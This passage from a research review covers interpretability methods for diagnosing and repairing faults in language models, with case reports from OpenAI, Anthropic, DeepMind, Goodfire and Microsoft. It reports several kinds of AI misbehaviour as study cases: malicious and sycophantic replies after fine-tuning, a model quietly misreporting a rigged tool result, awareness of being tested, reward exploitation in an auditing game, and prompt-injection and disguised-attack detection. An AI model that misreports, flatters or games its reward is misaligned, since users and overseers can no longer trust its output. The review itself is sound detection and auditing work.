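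Wang and colleagues say that the features helped them make progress faster than simpler methods for working with internal states. They also point out that their case was easy because they already knew the fault, a grading model could detect it, and the fine-tuning had been short and narrow.

Two of the same researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), addressed a weakness in this ranking a few months later in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They note that the features whose activity changes most do not necessarily cause the behaviour. For instance, fine-tuning could strengthen a feature for medical vocabulary that does not make any reply malicious. Steering would reveal this, but steering every feature takes too much computing, so a causal feature that ranks too low is never tested.

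They therefore rank features by an estimate of their effect on a particular reply. Let $L$ be the model's loss on that reply, which is lower when the reply is more probable, and $g_t$ its gradient at prompt token $t$. If $a_t$ is the state at that token, $\bar{a}$ the average state over many prompts and $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, the score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

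This is attribution patching with an average as the replacement. The score is high only if the feature is unusually active and its activity makes the reply more probable. A gradient alone would also pick out features that could produce the reply but were inactive when the model wrote it. The researchers isolate the fault by subtracting the score for a good reply to the same prompt and averaging over many pairs. The ranking requires only the faulty model, although they used a separate aligned model for part of the test.

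They compared the two rankings on a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of replies, and on a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, using 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from the fault than the top 100 by change in activity, and had a larger average effect. The researchers also measured the typical range of effects from random features, so readers can see which features had a larger effect than a random one would.

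The same feature came first in both cases. It responded to extreme and emotionally charged political writing, and steering an aligned model with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest effects of any feature tested in that direction. Because it produces two such different faults, the feature may control tone in general, in which case suppressing it could also affect legitimate text, such as a heated speech a user has requested. The result shows that the feature can cause each fault, but it does not establish why the second model had learned to endorse its users' beliefs.

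### An audit of the scores behind a refusal repair

The OpenAI post compared two ways of choosing what to change. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared more of them, using the same repair method each time. The method sets whole rows of weight matrices to zero, without retraining. Each row holds the weights that produce one output number. Any difference between two repairs of the same size must therefore come from which rows they removed.

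Their first experiment concerned general language ability. They ranked all the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by several scores and removed the 30% ranked lowest in importance by each score. They also computed the scores on both 8 and 128 texts, since developers may consider a ranking reliable if it barely changes with more data.

| Score | Correlation between the two rankings | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
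| Wanda, adapted to rows | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66.1 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

The two most stable rankings were by far the worst guides, because a score can consistently measure the wrong thing. Wanda's result doesn't contradict its success in compression. There it ranked single weights against others in the same row, which is much easier than ranking entire rows across all layers. Even in the best result in the table, the model was badly damaged.

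One control weakens the case for LRP in this experiment. When Eswar and colleagues removed random rows, matching the number LRP had selected in each layer, perplexity was 459, lower than when they removed the rows LRP selected. LRP's selection was good across layers but poor within them. Integrated gradients passed the same control, with a perplexity of 97.8 against 1,301 for random rows.

The second experiment was a repair meant to make chat models refuse harmful requests they had been answering. Using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by how much they pushed the model towards complying with the harmful prompts in particular, and moved rows that mattered for general text down the ranking. They removed the top-ranked rows and tested the model on 500 new prompts of each kind. The table gives refusal rates on harmful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, alongside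 the average for three random selections that removed the same number of rows from each layer.

| Type of request | Rows removed | Refusals, rows chosen by LRP | Refusals, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Here LRP clearly identified useful rows within the layers, but the gaps between LRP and random removal overstate what the repair achieved. The intact model already refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, and removing random rows made it refuse less, so LRP's gain was about 33 points over the intact model, compared with 54 over random removal. For medical and legal requests, removing a tenth of the rows severely damaged the model whichever rows were removed, and its score on school mathematics fell to about zero. A model in that state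 may fail to refuse because it can no longer write a coherent refusal. The reported LRP rates are also the best of 36 settings, although neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 points.

The ranking by average activation made the model refuse less in every category. On hate prompts, its refusal rate fell from 48.8% to 12.4%.

LRP and integrated gradients both worked on hate and crime, but they chose largely different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows that either method put in its top 1% were in both lists. This is the redundancy described earlier, so Eswar and colleagues claim only that the rows are sufficient for the repair, not that they are the mechanism of refusal. Integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, while each method did better in half of the comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

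The side effects appeared only on other tests. In the hate and crime categories, the repaired Llama refused at most 8% of the harmless prompts paired with the harmful ones. On a separate set of harmless prompts that look harmful, refusals rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The hate and crime repairs also lowered scores on school mathematics by 22 to 34 points. Eswar and colleagues release the repaired models for research and mark them as not for deployment.

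### Controls for a repair

The control with random parts should match the repair in size, depth and type of change. Suppose that changing the located part fixes 80 of 100 failures. If changing random parts in the same layers fixes 70, the location explains very little of the repair's success. If it fixes only 5, the location matters, provided the randomly altered models still work well enough to answer normally. The engineer should also tune the strength of the change separately for the random parts, so that the located part doesn't do better merely because more strengths were tried on it. Three random choices are too few on their own, because by the formula used earlier for randomised networks they cannot give a p-value below 1/4.

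The test cases must be separate from those used to find the part and choose how strongly to change it. They should include the same fault in other wordings and formats, closely related cases in which the model should behave as before, and tasks unrelated to the fault. The test also needs enough cases. If a repair breaks none of 100 cases that used to work, it could still break about 3% of such cases overall, because a repair with that failure rate would pass the test about one time in twenty.

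The last comparison is with repairs that need no explanation. An engineer who has already collected failures and correct answers to compute the scores can fine-tune on the same examples, and should then test both repaired models on the same held-out cases. The fine-tuned model may well do better. That would not make the explanation false, but it would mean the engineer did not need it for this repair.

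A prompt change takes even less work and is easy to undo. In the refusal experiment, it would be an added instruction to decline hateful or criminal requests. A fair comparison would measure how many harmful requests each version refuses when both refuse the same share of harmless ones, and how well each still does mathematics.

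## Real failures and developers' case reports

Researchers can check a repair against controls when they planted the fault themselves or chose one that is easy to reproduce. An engineer whose product starts failing has no known diagnosis to check against and may have only a few examples of the failure. There is less evidence about such failures, and much of it comes from companies describing their own systems.

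### Errors on ordinary benchmarks

Tan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, came closest to a systematic test. They collected 926 failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and tried to explain them using AttnLRP with the contrastive target (the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one). They could not apply the method to most of these failures, because it needs one identifiable wrong token and an alternative that would have made the answer correct.

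| Benchmark | Kind of task | Failures | Share with a usable pair of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Using tools as an agent | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% |

These shares add up to about 196 failures, or 21% of the total. On IFEval and GAIA2, the researchers dropped about two-thirds of all failures because they found no suitable alternative token. On EvalPlus, they could not identify the first wrong token in 43% of failures. A mistake that builds up over several steps may not begin at any single token, so the study provides little evidence about such errors.

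Two annotators read the heat maps and judged whether each one revealed why the model had gone wrong. When it did not, they turned to the attribution graph. The heat map was enough in most cases on every benchmark except MATH. In a detailed analysis of 57 cases from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, it was enough in 34. The percentages in the table imply about 145 usable cases on those three benchmarks, and the paper does not explain the difference. Using both heat maps and graphs, the annotators counted 18 of 21 errors on IFEval as explained in their first round of labelling, along with 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

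One of the mathematical failures shows why. The model had written that $1.0175^{20}$ is approximately 1.4, and continued with the digit 0 when it should have written 1. No word in the prompt supplies the correct digit, so the model has to calculate it, and a score for each token or internal state does not show which step of the calculation failed. Tan and colleagues think finding that step would require tracing individual neurons.

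The other diagnoses are less informative than they look. In one case, the user asked for a travel itinerary without commas and the model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the error but received no negative score, so the diagnosis was that the model had given the word too little weight. This was the most common type of diagnosis on all four benchmarks. But the contrastive target is positive whenever a model prefers the wrong token, so the scores will usually favour the error on balance, and some word that should have opposed it will look too weak. The heat map only adds the identity of that word.

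The same objection applies to a comparison with larger models. Tan and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters corrected most of the small model's errors on IFEval, and that the instructions had clearly negative scores in these models. They took this as evidence that the larger models had improved for the right reason. But the target is negative for any model that prefers the right token, so some of the scores had to be negative.

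Whether a heat map explains an error was also a matter of opinion. The two annotators agreed in 71% of cases on IFEval, 50% on MATH and 47% on EvalPlus before they discussed their definitions. Afterwards they agreed in 88% of cases on EvalPlus, the only benchmark with a second agreement rate. They had learned to apply the labels the same way, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction they were still judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

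A masking test provides better evidence. For 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked input tokens in order of their scores until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP, 2.0 with the version of LRP that treats attention weights as constants, and 3.7 with gradients. Both LRP methods succeeded in all 60 cases. The model only had to abandon the wrong token, not choose the right one, though Tan and colleagues call this a fix. They give no figure for masking random tokens. The input also includes the answer so far, so some masked tokens may be the model's own words, which an engineer cannot rewrite in the prompt.

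They also report, based on 23 attribution graphs, that the largest shifts in relevance came in the last six to eight layers. They suggest making corrections there but did not test any. Hase and colleagues' experiments with factual edits give reason to doubt this suggestion, because the layers that tracing picked out were not reliably the best ones to edit.

### Turning internal states into text

Developers who examine their own models often begin with no clear idea of the cause, so they can't specify a pair of tokens or a property to probe for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic uses in this situation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser $V$ receives an internal state $h$ from the model under study and writes a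 short text $z$ about it. The reconstructor $R$ receives only the text and tries to rebuild the state. Training minimises the average error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor is trained by regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more accurately the reconstructor can rebuild the state from the verbaliser's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average state and 1 if it rebuilds every state exactly. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

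Both parts start as copies of the model under study. A copy that has never received an internal state as input writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on passages paired with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They prompted Opus to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each passage. This gave the texts a readable style but also introduced biases that the researchers acknowledge they did not study carefully.

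The training objective does not measure whether the sentences in the text are true. In principle, the two parts could even develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The objective does not involve the model's output either, so the text describes what a state contains, like the result of a probe. To connect the text to the output, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into states, and added the difference to the model's own state. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers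 changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and added the resulting difference at a single token, odd answers increased more than when they added a random direction. A repair needs this kind of controlled test, but the behaviour tested here was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

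### English questions answered in Russian

In Anthropic's clearest debugging case, early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language even though the prompt was entirely in English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the autoencoder over a conversation that had switched to Russian. Its texts described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. When the researchers replaced the word "vodka", which came later, with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

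They then took five conversations, each ending in a switch to a different language, and counted how often the autoencoder's descriptions named each language. The language of the eventual answer appeared consistently, well before the model began writing the answer, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This rules out that the autoencoder mentions foreign languages at random. However, because all five conversations ended in a switch, the count does not show whether the same descriptions would appear in a conversation that stayed in English.

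The texts mentioned the language so early and persistently that the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language, a model trained on these pairs would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

The discovery of the data is stronger evidence than anything in the texts, because it does not depend on whether the autoencoder is faithful. The evidence is still incomplete, since the account includes no result from a model retrained without those examples. The autoencoder's contribution was to suggest where to look, and a simpler search might also have found the examples. Once an engineer thinks of comparing the language of each training prompt with the language of its reply, a standard language detector can find the mismatches.

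### Invented details

The autoencoder's texts often contain false statements. One text, for a passage on Korean historical records, included the name of a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Another included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract the checkable claims from such texts and compare them with the original passage. Claims about the general subject were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were at least related to the passage. The rate of false claims did not fall as training continued.

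A claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the texts for several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

Unlike a claim about the passage, a claim about what the model was computing can't be checked by reading the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore indirectly tested one such claim, that a model represents its situation as a safety test without writing this in its output. They compared real evaluations with ordinary traffic, rewrote evaluation prompts to make them more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from a direction linked to being tested. The share of conversations in which the texts mentioned a test generally changed as predicted. This supports comparisons between conditions, but the researchers warn against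 taking the percentages literally. On one evaluation, the autoencoder detected awareness of being tested less often than the model openly wrote about it.

### The tool result that the model ignored

In another case from the audit of Opus 4.6, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

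The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and used this stored answer when it replied. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy at that point but had not planned to deceive.

They checked the first part with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each learned feature influenced the answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active throughout the original question. The answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's result, but more on the stored one.

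The two methods fail in different ways, so their agreement is some evidence. A sparse autoencoder does not write prose, so it cannot invent a story about a cached answer. But the graph is itself an estimate, and it does not show whether the model was being deceptive. A more direct test would be to suppress the features for 91 and see whether the model then reports 492. The researchers recommend using the autoencoder that writes the texts to form a hypothesis and a slower method to test it, which is sensible given how many false details the texts contain.

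### An auditing result and its price

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the autoencoder on a problem with a known answer. They gave an agent the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. To win, the agent had to identify this root cause, not just list the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with the autoencoder but without the training data won in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model's internals.

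The researchers knew from earlier work which layer had a feature for the hidden motive, and they trained the autoencoder on that layer. An ordinary auditor would not have this help. Autoencoders trained on a later layer often revealed the model's individual habits but never the motive. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, the autoencoder brought no benefit, because search alone easily found the documents that had planted the behaviour. When the agent could also search the data from later training, it mostly looked there instead, and the autoencoder raised its success rate. The autoencoder is therefore most useful to an auditor who lacks the data or does not know where to search in it.

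It also requires a lot of computing. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Each internal state then produces about 500 tokens of text, so the researchers consider it impractical to read every position of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An engineer with a long agent log therefore has to guess which part to examine.

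### Tracing an answer to a passage

Many products answer from retrieved documents, so the cause of a wrong answer may be a passage that an engineer can correct or delete. *ContextCite* (2024) sets out this task in terms of the probability that a model gives to its whole response $R$, consisting of tokens $r_1, r_2, \dots$, given a context $C$ and a query $Q$:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

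An engineer can leave out one passage and recompute the probability of the same response. Suppose the response contains a wrong date three tokens long, and leaving out a certain newsletter lowers the probability of each of those tokens from 0.8 to 0.1. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, the probability of the response falls by a factor of $8^3 = 512$. Removing an irrelevant passage would leave it almost unchanged.

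Scoring every passage in a long context takes many runs. *TracLLM* (2025) aims to make existing attribution methods, such as those based on Shapley values, practical for long contexts. It uses a selective search to save computation and combines several scores to reduce noise. Even a simple halving search can greatly reduce the number of runs. If exactly one of 1,024 passages caused the answer, an engineer can find it in ten runs by removing half of the passages, checking whether the answer changes, and repeating the process on the half that contains the cause. The halving search fails, however, if two passages in different halves contain the same wrong date, because of the redundancy described earlier.

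*AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention weights instead, and reports significantly better results than earlier tracing methods. It covers attacks in which someone hides instructions or plants false information in a document. Its success does not contradict the experiments against attention as an explanation, because here the engineer needs only a short list of suspect passages and can test each one by deleting it. An attacker also writes a passage to control the answer, so it probably leaves a clearer trace than an outdated paragraph that had just enough influence to change the answer.

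Tracing methods can score only the passages that reached the model. If the retrieval step failed to fetch the current price list, the trace will correctly point to the old one as the source of the answer, but deleting the old list will not supply the new price.

### Probes in production at Google

Companies have also used probes in products, mostly as detectors. Detecting a property is much easier than explaining an output, because the probe only has to be right about the text, whether or not the model uses that property.

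*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes run on internal states that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes anyway, so they add very little computation. The simplest one, which applies a linear probe to every token and averages the scores, missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones.

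This happens because the scores are averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Suppose each token of an attack scores +10 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 500 attack tokens and 500 harmless ones averages 4.5. With 500 attack tokens among 900,000, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as the −1 of an entirely harmless prompt.

One remedy is to take the highest score in the text instead of the average, but a longer text is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores high. Kramár and colleagues compared several compromises. One smooths a linear probe's scores with a moving average and takes the maximum. The probe they selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The table gives error rates in percent, including those of Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to classify the same requests.

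| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69 | 99.13 | 47.56 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.37 | 1.73 | 14.15 | 13.55 | 75.41 |
| Selected probe | 8.58 | 3.03 | 42.46 | 1.23 | 11.48 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.40 | 1.34 | 35.50 | 1.17 | 4.92 |
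| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 | 6.06 | 20.65 | 0.7 | 19.67 |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts but still handled long ones. Training on long prompts gave similar results but was 22 times as expensive. No detector was best at everything. Disguised attacks remained a serious weakness, and the selected probe missed more than 40% of them.

A low false-alarm rate can also be misleading when attacks are rare. If one in 10,000 long prompts were an attack, a detector that flags 1.23% of harmless prompts would raise about 123 false alarms for every attack in the traffic. One solution is to use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and pass the uncertain cases to a prompted language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified 8% of the prompts, the combined system made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of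 error were wide.

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the deployment of probes in public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, which include synthetic conversations and artificially lengthened prompts, so they do not measure how many attacks the deployed probes catch.

### Learned features at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses learned features to find personal information in messages to its AI agent, so that it can filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses before further processing. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders as a safeguard for language models in a business. The report was published by Goodfire, a company that works on explaining models, and describes its own work for a client.

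The probes read the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the user and processes the same message. A sparse autoencoder turns these states into features, and a classifier uses them to label each token as personal information or not. Because the probes do not read the states of the model that answers the user, an engineer could not use the result to explain anything the agent wrote.

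To protect privacy, Goodfire trained all its detectors on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. Probes on learned features lost much less accuracy on the real messages than probes on raw states did. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team found the reverse when they trained on one kind of text and tested on another. Goodfire suggests several possible reasons for the difference: a larger gap between training and test data, a smaller autoencoder, decisions about single tokens instead of whole prompts, and the use of Japanese. On English data alone, the learned features had no advantage. The notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast interview with two of Goodfire's staff, also list personal information among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw states.

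Goodfire's feature-based probe achieved an F1 score of 96% at finding personal information, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find it. This favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples. DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task, is a fairer comparison. It found as many items as the feature-based probe when the boundaries had to match exactly, and more when a partial match was enough. Goodfire acknowledges that fine-tuning is better in some settings, but argues that a company can add more probes to the same small model at almost no extra cost, without changing the existing ones.

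### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI found one of the best-documented faults in a deployed model without using explanations of the model's internals. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was too familiar in tone. A researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the colleagues checking the model's language to include the word "goblin". They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

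The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then counted where the word "goblin" occurred. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. "Nerdy" responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

OpenAI next compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not contain them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. That explained the habit within the Nerdy style but not outside it. The company therefore tracked the words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. It then searched the data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that contained the words. Earlier models had probably written some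 of these examples, and so passed the habit on.

OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training and still had the habit, so the company added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI gives no measurements from a model trained after all these changes, though they would be the best test of the diagnosis.

The account does not mention any of OpenAI's internal tools, including the latent attribution described earlier. OpenAI didn't need them, because counting a word was enough to detect the fault. The switch of language in Anthropic's case was just as easy to detect in the output. But OpenAI had a large volume of user traffic in which the fault clustered under one setting, while Anthropic was examining checkpoints before release. With enough traffic, looking for such a cluster is the better first step. An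 explanation is more useful when the failures are few or have no obvious feature in common.

### What the reports leave out

Suppose a team applies a tool to 40 faults and finds the cause of four. It can publish four accurate accounts, and readers cannot tell from them that the tool failed on the other 36. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many faults it investigated without success. Tan and colleagues report how many failures they had to exclude, and their result looks much less impressive than a collection of chosen cases would.

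A flexible method also gives a reader many chances to find a pattern. At 500 tokens of explanation per internal state, a 1,000-token conversation produces half a million tokens, enough to find support for many theories. The dead salmon study's warning about false positives applies here as much as to brain scans. The language case is convincing because the theory led to a prediction about the training data that could have turned out false.

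The companies also have an interest in the outcome. Goodfire offers the kind of work it describes, and Anthropic has invested in explaining its models. This doesn't justify dismissing their figures, especially since both report results unfavorable to them, such as the fine-tuned DeBERTa result and the false claims in the autoencoder's texts. DeepMind's account is somewhat more credible because several of its researchers had earlier published their own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

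Outsiders can confirm only parts of these accounts. Users saw the goblins, and Gizmodo reports that some found OpenAI's instruction against the creatures in openly published code. This confirms the fault and the patch, but only OpenAI can examine the reward it blames for the fault. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the language case either, since it depends on unreleased checkpoints and private training data. But Anthropic has released its training code and autoencoders for several open models. Other researchers can fine-tune one of those models on English prompts with Russian replies, mixing in enough ordinary data to make the fault faint. They can then measure how often engineers find the cause with and without the autoencoder.
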